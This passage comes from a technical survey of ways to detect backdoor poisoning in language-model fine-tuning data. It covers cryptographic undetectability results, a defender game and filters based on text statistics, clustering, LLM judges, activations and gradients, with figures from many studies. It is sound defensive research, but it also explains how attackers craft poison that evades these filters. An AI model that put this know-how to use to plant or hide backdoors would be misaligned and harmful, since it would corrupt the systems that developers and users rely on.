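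|Pr(test flags a tampered model) − Pr(test flags a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only polynomially. The two probabilities are the test's recall and its false-positive rate, so a test that catches 90% of tampered models would also flag about 90% of clean ones.

The result depends on the bank's access to the model. If the bank can only send queries, the result covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. No efficient tester can then find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ, however many inputs it tries. A bank that can read the weights might still notice that something is there, because this proof only covers testing by queries.

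The result for a bank with full access to the weights and the training data is much narrower. It covers two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. For one kind, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, which is also the basis of post-quantum encryption. For the other, it makes a different hardness assumption. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a perfect check of the dataset would find nothing.

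Large language models differ greatly from these networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof compares a suspect model with clean weights from a known random distribution, and that no formula describes the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the approach to modern image models and reports that defences based on inspecting the weights failed, but it has no full proof, for the same reason. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for backdoors that stay undetectable however much computing power the tester has. It also describes an earlier extension that covers some language models, but only if even the honest models contain deliberately obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

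### Poison in an honest trainer's data

None of these theorems shows that poison in an honest trainer's dataset is undetectable. An attacker who can only add examples does not choose the weights or the random numbers, and the company can still inspect the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, given what spectral methods can detect. A company that fine-tunes a model with its own code and its own random numbers rules out the tampering these theorems describe at that stage, but not in the checkpoint it downloaded, because someone else trained it.

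Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result more favourable to defenders, which applies when the attacker's only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples (for a language model, the responses). Such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from equally many labelled examples. A model trained on the poisoned examples misbehaves on triggers and not on other inputs, so it must have learned to tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

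Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a large value at one secret position in a sequence of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule that ordinary training cannot learn, both sides stayed at about 50%. For three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, average accuracy was 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

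The proof is about working out the trigger rule, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a team usually doesn't have before release. The random sample of 12,000 in the previous section would contain about three examples. In the secret-position experiment, even with 100 examples, the defender was right only 51% to 59% of the time, little better than guessing. The defender may need far fewer examples for a simple trigger such as a name. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the text of their training inputs to the trigger rule, or who change the weights directly.

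### Detection as a game

Because a backdoored model can be impossible to recognise, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can at least recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 to every input:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from some class of functions.
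2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which pair it is.

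A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. If the attacker could see the trigger first, it could choose the function that returns 1 at the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always get a function with a single 1 and an input that gives 0, so it could only guess.

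With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class includes a function for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For a class with a large VC dimension *d*, the best possible confidence is

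max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain of winning only when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

In the winning method, the defender draws a batch of random inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones, and records the suspect function's answers. The defender trains a new function on these answers and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. After repeating this with many batches, the defender flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof allows batches of about 200,000 inputs and a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoor would have to affect no more than one input in a trillion for the same guarantee.

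The general method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time:

| Class of functions | Can a defender protect it efficiently? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once |
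| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Decision trees show that a defender can sometimes do better than relearning the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, ending at a leaf that holds the answer. Random inputs rarely end at a very deep leaf, but a backdoor that changes few answers must involve one, so the defender only needs to check how deep the input went.

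The negative result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Since neural networks can compute these scrambled programs, no efficient method can protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although it might well produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who knew the secret key used in their proof could easily find the trigger. A company with its full training data and records knows much more about how its model was made than the defender in the game does.

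The guarantees in the game's positive results do not cover an attacker who chooses the trigger, as a real attacker does. The defender in the game also judges one input at a time, which suits monitoring a model in use better than deciding whether to release it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A team can sometimes defend against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, so that a small change to the input cannot change the answer much. This protects only against changes smaller than the noise, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that is triggered by larger changes.

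Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop a more general approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. They introduce it with a program that should add numbers modulo *n* but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the total is wrong at most 45% of the time. A majority vote over many values of *u* is therefore almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to find out which inputs were bad.

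Similar methods provably work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a simple class that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the correct answers, so the attacker may have built the model in any way that leaves it accurate on average. The defender doesn't need to see the weights. For a linear function of *n* variables, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, and it gives answers accurate to within δ on every input, including those the attacker chose. With 100 variables, the error bound grows by a factor of 2,000.

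Good replies to customers have no known structure of this kind, so the proofs do not extend to language models. The nearest practical equivalent is further training on clean data, which has no such guarantee. The 2022 paper proves that a dishonest supplier can build a network that this kind of training does not change at all. Hu and colleagues installed a file-path backdoor by ordinary poisoning, and clean training did little to weaken it. A team that trains on clean data still has to check whether the backdoor is gone, which requires some way of finding the trigger.

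## Screening the text of each example

The detectors that need the least compute use only the text of the training examples, and a team can run nearly all of them before any training. Each looks for something odd, such as repetition, unusual words or text to which a language model assigns low probability. Running the fastest first leaves fewer examples for the slower ones to process.

### Removing duplicates

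Most teams already remove duplicates, because repeated text makes a model worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, which first computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) for each document and drops exact copies. MinHash, a quick way of estimating how much two documents overlap, then identifies likely near-duplicates, and a slower comparison checks most of them word by word. The pipeline keeps one document from each matching pair.

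The score here is the overlap *s*, the share of distinct short word sequences that two texts have in common. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses sequences of five words and 14 groups of eight hash values, and treats two documents as a match if all eight values agree in at least one group. The chance of a match is then

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

If two 60-word replies differ in a single word, their overlap is about 84% and the chance of a match is 98%. If they differ in three well-separated words, the overlap falls to 58% and the chance to about 16%. Comparing meanings instead of wording catches looser copies. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes doing this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method removes pairs whose cosine similarity is at least 0.92, where identical directions score 1.

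Deduplication can defeat an attacker who inserts the same example 100 times, because it leaves only one copy and the attack's success depends heavily on the number of poisoned examples. It doesn't remove poisoned examples that differ from one another. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their filters, the same amount of their inserted text survived.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found the same contrast in material that opponents of AI serve to web crawlers. A public web archive had stored 179 pages from one blogger's trap for crawlers, but only 55 were distinct. It had also stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors, and all of them were distinct.

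Most duplicates have innocent causes, so they are weak evidence of tampering. A checker should still record how many copies of each text exist before deleting the extras, as *FineWeb2* does for other reasons. An instruction that appears 20 times in a dataset where most appear once is worth inspecting, and without the recorded counts, deduplication would hide that repetition.

### Comparing word frequencies

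The next check divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference set of similar text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) treats a word that is missing from the reference set as if it had appeared once, to avoid dividing by zero. It sets the threshold so that the check flags 5% of the examples in a separate clean dataset.

Suppose the travel company has 10,000 older conversations that it trusts. The name Odile Marchetti appears 100 times in the new data and never in the old, so its ratio is 100. "Lisbon" appears 300 times in the new data and 250 in the old, for a ratio of 1.2. The name stands out, but a harmless new word would too, such as "Madeira" if the company had just started flying there.

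A dataset with labels can serve as its own reference. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews. They scored every word *w* by

LLR(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | positive) / P(*w* | negative) ]

where each probability is the word's share of all the words in those reviews. "Seriously" scored 2.71, the highest of any word, and the next scored 2.34. They used two standard deviations above the mean as the mark of an unusual score, which "seriously" also passed at poison rates of 1% and 3%.

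That threshold is so loose that about 230 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would pass it if the scores followed a bell curve. Raghuram and colleagues therefore inserted the top-scoring words into negative reviews to see which ones changed the model's answer. "Seriously" did so 91% of the time, far more often than the others. This second step requires the fine-tuned model as well as the text. An attack that flips labels needs far fewer poisoned examples. For that attack, and for one that rotated synonyms, the threshold had to be even looser, which left more words to test.

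Word counts work best when the trigger is rare in the rest of the data, and less well when it is made of common words or is a writing style. In the date-triggered dataset, "2025" looks suspicious only if clean prompts rarely mention that year.

### Perplexity, loss and text quality

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to measure how broken a model's output was, but it can also score a training example. If the text has *L* tokens and the model gives each token *x*ₜ the probability *p*(*x*ₜ) after reading the ones before it, then

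perplexity = exp( −(1/*L*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ) )

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The usual filter removes examples with high perplexity. If the team sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of a trusted set, it will lose about 5% of its clean examples, provided they resemble the trusted ones.

ONION removes one word at a time from a text and flags any word whose removal makes the rest more predictable. It checks individual words because a single strange word barely changes the perplexity of a long text. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ONION on three datasets with rare-word triggers. It found all the poisoned examples but also flagged between 58.7% and 85.4% of the clean ones. They used a threshold of zero,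 which ONION's developers suggest for unfamiliar data, so even a slight improvement in fluency counted. A stricter threshold would flag fewer clean examples, but choosing one requires clean data of the same kind.

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report partial success with filtering based on perplexity scores from several models. They poisoned a Hindi text classifier using either a rare word or a natural sentence as the trigger. Filtering reduced the attacks' average success rates by 46.4% and 44.1% respectively, but left a working backdoor in many cases.

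Loss is the same calculation without the final exponential, applied only to the response, given the prompt. Unlike the other filters here, it usually requires some training first, typically on the suspect data itself. The idea is that a poisoned response contradicts what the model has learned from the clean examples, so it should be hard to predict and have a high loss.

Teams that build large text collections also use quality filters, which apply rules about punctuation and symbols or use a classifier to rate each page. The crude poison in *Winter Soldier* failed such a classifier, but Poison Fountain's text scores rather well. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators check a sample of it, and they found errors in 110 of 158 text documents. Yet a classifier trained to rate educational value gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary curated web text.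 Another classifier scored 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

Some of the filters removed most of Poison Fountain's text, but they did so because much of it is written like technical documentation, which they also remove. The pipeline behind FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, kept 13.0% of the poisoned text and only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. One of its rules rejects pages on which too many words contain no letters. A pipeline made for code kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories.

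### Finding outliers among text embeddings

A checker can also find unusual examples by running each one through a small, ready-made encoder and looking for embeddings far from the rest. This differs from examining the activations of the model being fine-tuned, because the encoder was not trained on the poisoned data and so cannot have learned the backdoor.

An isolation forest, one of the detectors that Draganov and colleagues tried, cuts the space of embeddings at random places until each point is alone. Points far from the others take fewer cuts to isolate, so a lower average number of cuts means a more suspicious example. Most detectors of this kind have no natural threshold, so the user decides what share of the data to flag.

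Embedding-based outlier detectors are good at finding examples about the wrong subject, such as a recipe among the travel company's conversations. They are less useful when poisoned examples cover the same subjects as clean ones. A multilingual encoder might place a German reply close to its English translation, in which case the poisoned German replies would look normal. The detectors would also be likely to flag real customers who ask about travelling with a cello, because such questions are rare.

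### Clustering the responses

An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has to demonstrate it in the responses, and may do so in much the same way each time. Chen and colleagues look for poisoned examples by finding responses that are too similar to one another. This is almost the opposite of searching for outliers, because it assumes that clean responses vary more than poisoned ones.

Tests of the method used two datasets of translations between English and Chinese and one of question-answer pairs. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure. The poisoned responses contained fixed phrases, such as "Get out of my way!" after an otherwise correct translation.

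The method has four steps:

1. A small reference model writes its own response to every prompt. The checker splits the response in the dataset into short sentences and measures what percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference model's response. If any sentence scores below 10 out of 100, the whole example is suspicious.
2. The checker turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector (term frequency–inverse document frequency), with one number per word. In the simplest version, this number is the word's count in the response multiplied by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of responses and *n* is how many of them contain the word.
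3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into at most ten clusters. The checker tries different numbers of clusters and stops where adding another no longer makes them much tighter.
4. For each cluster, the checker computes the average distance from its members to its centre. It keeps the cluster with the largest average and deletes all the others.

Splitting up the response in the first step stops a long, correct translation from hiding a short insertion. The weighting in the second step makes a repeated phrase stand out. If 50 of 1,000 suspicious responses contain a word, its weight is ln(20), or about 3, while a word found in 900 of them has a weight of about 0.1. Responses that share several heavily weighted words end up close together.

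On the full datasets, the method found between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. In Llama-2-7B, an older open model, the backdoors worked between 79.9% and 98.7% of the time without a defence and never worked after filtering.

Cleaning up the prompts instead was much less effective. Translating them into another language and back removed 98.7% of the interjection triggers from one dataset, but the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time because the malicious responses remained in the training data.

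The two halves of the method depend on each other. These are the results on a random 10,000 translations at a poison rate of 1%, the same size and rate as in the travel company's dataset, with recall first and the false-positive rate second:

| Trigger | Reference model only | Clustering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 14.9% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 65.4% / 0.0% |
| Pair of interjections | 100% / 14.7% | 67.8% / 23.5% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
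| Sentence structure | 100% / 14.7% | 99.0% / 43.8% | 99.0% / 0.0% |

The 65.4% result is a reason for caution when using the method on small datasets. The rare-word attack used three different phrases, so the method would miss about a third of the poison if one phrase ended up in the cluster that the checker keeps. Clustering alone also needs so much memory that a machine with 256 gigabytes could not run it on one of the full translation datasets.

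A more basic problem with the deletion rule is that it deletes examples even from clean data, whenever k-means makes at least two clusters. On clean versions of the three datasets, the method deleted 4.74%, 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples. Deletion alone is therefore not evidence of tampering. Someone has to read part of the deleted cluster to check, which is quick if its members share a phrase.

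The reference model doesn't need to be large. Models with 9 million to 610 million parameters did about equally well in the first step, and one with a different backdoor worked just as well. But these results are for translation, which has a limited range of right answers. Two good replies to a customer may share hardly any two-word sequences, in which case the first step would mark nearly everything as suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses to open questions remains difficult.

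The method would probably still catch the travel company's German replies, because they share common German words that the English ones lack. Poison that recommends one hotel in a hundred different ways and responses in which only a number is wrong would be much harder to find.

### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge can assess an example's meaning, which none of the methods above can do. If it returns a score, the team can set a threshold on a trusted set as before. If it returns a yes-or-no verdict instead, the team can make it stricter only by changing its instructions.

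*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* includes a full set of instructions for a judge screening maths and coding examples. The judge checks whether the example fits the intended task, whether the response addresses the request, and whether either the request or the response is harmful, exposes private information or tries to get around safeguards. One clear violation is enough to remove the example. The judge must also ignore any instructions inside the example, since an attacker could include one telling it to approve.

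A judge that reads one example at a time has the same difficulty as a human reviewer who sees a single German reply. Draganov and colleagues partly solve this problem by having the judge first read 1,000 examples and list any suspicious themes, then remove every example that matches one. They found that judges and word-frequency filters stop standard poisoning, but none of the 11 dataset defences they tried stopped an attack they designed themselves.

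Judges are good at recognising openly bad content, such as the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's test. They are less reliable when the text reads well but contains a false statement or a bug. Zhang and colleagues had six language models label Poison Fountain's output using the same four criteria as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92.

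### Two tests on ordinary-looking poison

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tried perplexity and loss filters on poisoned data for three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They computed the perplexity of the prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, and the loss of the responses with the model being attacked, after training it on the poisoned data for two passes. Both filters treated high scores as suspicious.

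| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Perplexity AUROC | Loss AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Harmless requests | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

All six AUROCs are below 0.5, so both filters ranked poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. On the last two tasks, nearly every poisoned response had a lower loss than every clean one. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples among the multiple-choice questions and none in the other two datasets. A team using either filter would have deleted mostly clean examples and slightly increased the poison rate.

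The other test, from *The Privacy Fallacy*, had 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The examples were maths problems, and the poison was meant to make the model reveal other contributors' data. Three text anomaly detectors each examined the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together, and the LLM judge examined complete examples, making ten set-ups in all. The detectors had the advantage of a threshold that flagged 2% of the data, which was the true poison rate.

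Five of the ten set-ups found nothing. The best set-up applied CVDD (Context Vector Data Description) to the responses and had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. CVDD learns a few typical patterns from text and flags whatever fits none of them. The judge had a recall of 4.1% and a precision of 1.7%. Picking examples at random would have given a precision of about 1.9%.

A detector called DATE had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2% when the researchers applied it to the instructions, after removing duplicates. If DATE flagged 2% of the remaining instructions, or about 100, only two of those were poisoned. Two is 40% of five, so the 100 poisoned examples apparently contained about five distinct instructions, each repeated about 20 times. Counting repeated instructions might have revealed more than any of the ten set-ups, provided that the clean instructions repeated less.

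The filters failed in both tests for much the same reason. They detect odd text, but a competent attacker can avoid writing any. In two of Wu and colleagues' three tasks, the trigger was a topic that real users also write about, so the attacker did not have to insert anything unusual. In the other test, the judge's instructions covered harm, relevance and privacy, which gave it no obvious reason to reject a well-written maths example about the right subject. The harm comes from the rule that such examples teach together.

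### Reversing a filter that points the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.000 is as informative as an AUROC of 1.000. If the filters flagged low scores instead of high ones, each AUROC would become one minus its value in the table. The loss filter would have AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, and the perplexity filter 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

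The loss may be low because the poisoned examples all teach one simple rule, and after two passes through the data the model has learned it and can easily predict their responses. Before the model learns the rule, the same responses may well be hard to predict. Whether the team should flag examples with low loss or high loss could therefore depend on when in training it measures the loss.

Poisoned text can have higher or lower perplexity than clean text. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for ordinary curated web text, so a filter for high perplexity would tend to keep it. When Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews with a rare-word trigger, a filter for high perplexity removed a larger share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, but only by 3.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues knew which examples were poisoned, so they could tell which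 way to reverse their filters. A team checking a real dataset does not have this information. If a filter had an AUROC of 0.9 on half of all attacks and 0.1 on the other half, its average would be 0.5 whichever direction the team chose.

A filter can flag both unusually low and unusually high perplexities if it isn't known which way the poison shifts them. Suppose that the logarithms of the perplexities follow bell curves of equal width. For the harmless requests, a filter that flagged only the lowest scores, with a 5% false-positive rate, would catch about 62% of the poison. Splitting the same 5% between the two ends would catch about 50%. That is a modest loss for not having to know the direction, but a 5% false-positive rate would still mean about 50,000 false alarms in a dataset of a million examples.

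For the multiple-choice questions, the same calculation gives 9% when the direction is known and 6% when it isn't, barely better than flagging 5% of the data at random. The poisoned prompts were only slightly more predictable than the clean ones, so few of them fell at either end of the scale. An attacker can also measure the perplexity of examples before submitting them and keep only those that score near the middle.

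## Screening with the model's activations and gradients

An attacker has less control over what a poisoned example does inside the model than over how it reads. Suppose the travel company's dataset also contains clean German replies to customers who wrote in German. A model that has learned the backdoor then answers in German either because the customer's message is in German or because it mentions Odile Marchetti. The text of the reply doesn't show which reason applied, but the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, might.

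Per-example gradients, which show how training on a single example would change the model's weights, can also reveal poisoned examples. Most clean replies make small adjustments to things the model already does well, while a poisoned reply teaches it a new link between a name and a language. A team can compute gradients before any fine-tuning, but it has to train a model on the suspect data before it can see a learned backdoor in the activations. Both approaches need access to the weights.

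### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, presented what they believed was the first method for finding backdoor poison without a trusted set. (They are not the team that clustered the responses in translation datasets.) The method is for classifiers, models that give each input one of a fixed set of labels:

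1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Group the examples by the label the model gives them, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step matters because k-means makes two clusters even if every example is clean. The most reliable test was to retrain the model without one cluster and see how the new model labels the removed examples. If they are stop signs that an attacker labelled as speed limits, the new model will mostly call them stop signs. A test that takes less compute is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean groups split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a poisoned group splits according to its poison rate.

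In a test on handwritten digits with a 10% poison rate, clustering the model's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images gave 58.6%, so training had made the poisoned images easier to separate. The method also made no mistakes on a set of film reviews in which 10% of those labelled negative were positive reviews with an invented username added at the end.

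These are high poison rates, and k-means works poorly at low ones. It chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances within clusters, and when poison is rare, splitting the clean examples in half reduces them more than separating out the poison. If clean activations follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation in every direction, a rough calculation shows that poison at a 10% rate must lie at least 2.7 standard deviations from the clean average for k-means to separate it. At 0.025%, the rate in the illustrative million, it would have to lie about 50 standard deviations away.

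Clustering activations can fail even when a label has 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested clustering on CIFAR-10, where each label has 5,000 images. They added 500 poisoned images to one label, using a single changed pixel as the trigger. The backdoor worked 94% of the time without a defence and 82% of the time after clustering, even though the researchers had told the method which cluster to delete from. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the same single-pixel trigger as an example of a pattern too subtle to separate the activations of poisoned and clean images well.

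### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the activations vary most, instead of dividing them into two clusters. If a group of poisoned examples lies far from the clean ones, the activations vary more along the line between the two groups.

The method also starts by training a model on the suspect data. For each label, let *R*(*x*ᵢ) be the list of activations for example *x*ᵢ at a late layer, and let *R̂* be the average of these lists. The checker subtracts *R̂* from each list and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the top singular vector *v*, the direction of greatest variation. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

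τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)²

The checker removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model from scratch. They remove 1.5 times the maximum number of examples they think could be poisoned, so the method needs an upper bound on the poison rate. Like the response-clustering method, it removes examples even when the data is clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with poison rates of 5% and 10% within one label. It usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even then, the backdoor worked on 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. The method also removed every poisoned image from a label that combined cats and dogs, so it can tolerate some variety among the clean examples.

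### How far away poison has to be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poison rate within a label, μ_D the average of the clean representations and μ_W the average of the poisoned ones. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the distance along *v* catches all but a share ε of the poisoned examples and flags less than a share ε of the clean ones.

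With σ = 1, the distance between the two averages must be at least √(6/0.05), or about 11, at a 5% poison rate, and at least √(6/0.00025), or about 155, at 0.025%. The required distance grows because the poison adds only ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance to the variance along the line between the averages. The last column of this table shows how little that is when poison is rare.

| Poison rate | Distance that guarantees detection | Variance added by poison at a distance of 11 |
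|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 24 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 0.12 |
| 0.025% | 155 | 0.03 |

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the poison adds several times as much variance as the clean examples have in any direction, so the top singular vector *v* points roughly towards the poisoned examples. At 0.025%, it adds only 0.03, while the variance in some unrelated direction, such as the length of the reply, may already be 1. *v* then measures length, and the poisoned examples get ordinary scores even though they lie 11 standard deviations from the clean average.

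This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so rare poison at a distance below 155 may or may not escape. The proof has to cover every distribution with the given variance, including ones with many extreme values, and Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary. If the clean examples varied equally in every direction, even an extra 0.03 of variance would make the poison's direction the top one, given enough data. If they also followed a bell curve, almost none would lie near 11 standard deviations out, and the poison would be easy to separate.

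The amount of data matters because the lemma assumes that the checker knows the exact averages and variances. A version for real samples replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the two distances to about 14 and 200. It also requires on the order of *d* ln(*n*)/ε examples, where *d* is the number of activations per example and *n* is the number of examples. With 4,096 activations, a million examples and ε at 0.025%, the requirement is about 230 million examples before any constant factor. This too is a requirement of the proof, and screening may work with fewer examples.

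Poisoned examples are harder to detect in customer conversations because the conversations have no labels. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are 5% of one label but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. Without labels, a checker would have to treat all the images as one group and would need a distance of about 35 instead of 11. The clean images would also vary more. Researchers are still adapting the method to models that process text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models of program code. Every attack in the paper succeeded completely, even at a 1% poison rate.

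### Rescaling the clean variation

SPECTRE tries to make spectral signatures work when variation among the clean examples hides the poison. Hayase and colleagues whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. This requires the average of the clean examples and their covariance, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Since nobody knows which examples are clean, they estimate both using robust estimators, which a small share of bad data cannot shift far.

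For each label, the method reduces the activations to the *k* directions of greatest variation and makes robust estimates of the clean average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. It then whitens each example's reduced activations *h*ᵢ and scores the result:

*h̃*ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (*h*ᵢ − μ̂)

τᵢ = *h̃*ᵢᵀ *Q* *h̃*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp( α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix *Q* gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still have unusually high variance. Every direction counts equally when α = 0, and only the direction of largest variance counts when α is very large, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which also catches poison spread over several directions. As before, the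 checker removes 1.5 times as many examples as are assumed to be poisoned.

SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisoned images added to a label's 5,000 images. It removed none without whitening, and 51 with an ordinary covariance estimate, which the poison distorts. On the same data, the backdoor worked 63% of the time with no defence, 83% after filtering with spectral signatures, and never after SPECTRE. The spectral signatures filter made the backdoor more effective because it deleted clean images, which raised the proportion of poisoned ones.

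The method also found all the poison in tests with 62 poisoned images per label, about 1.2%, but that is about 50 times the 0.025% rate in the illustrative million. At 0.025%, poison at a whitened distance of 11 adds about 3% to the variance in its direction, so it would stand out only if the error in the covariance estimate were smaller than 3%. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later found SPECTRE unreliable on some image datasets.

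### Entropy of each example's gradient

All three methods above compare examples with one another, so they work poorly when there are too few poisoned examples to form a visible group. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by itself, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. It examines the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

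To save time, they keep only an eighth of this gradient's rows and an eighth of its columns. They then compute its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of 16 separate directions. Dividing each value by their total gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and the score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

*H* = −(1/ln 16) Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

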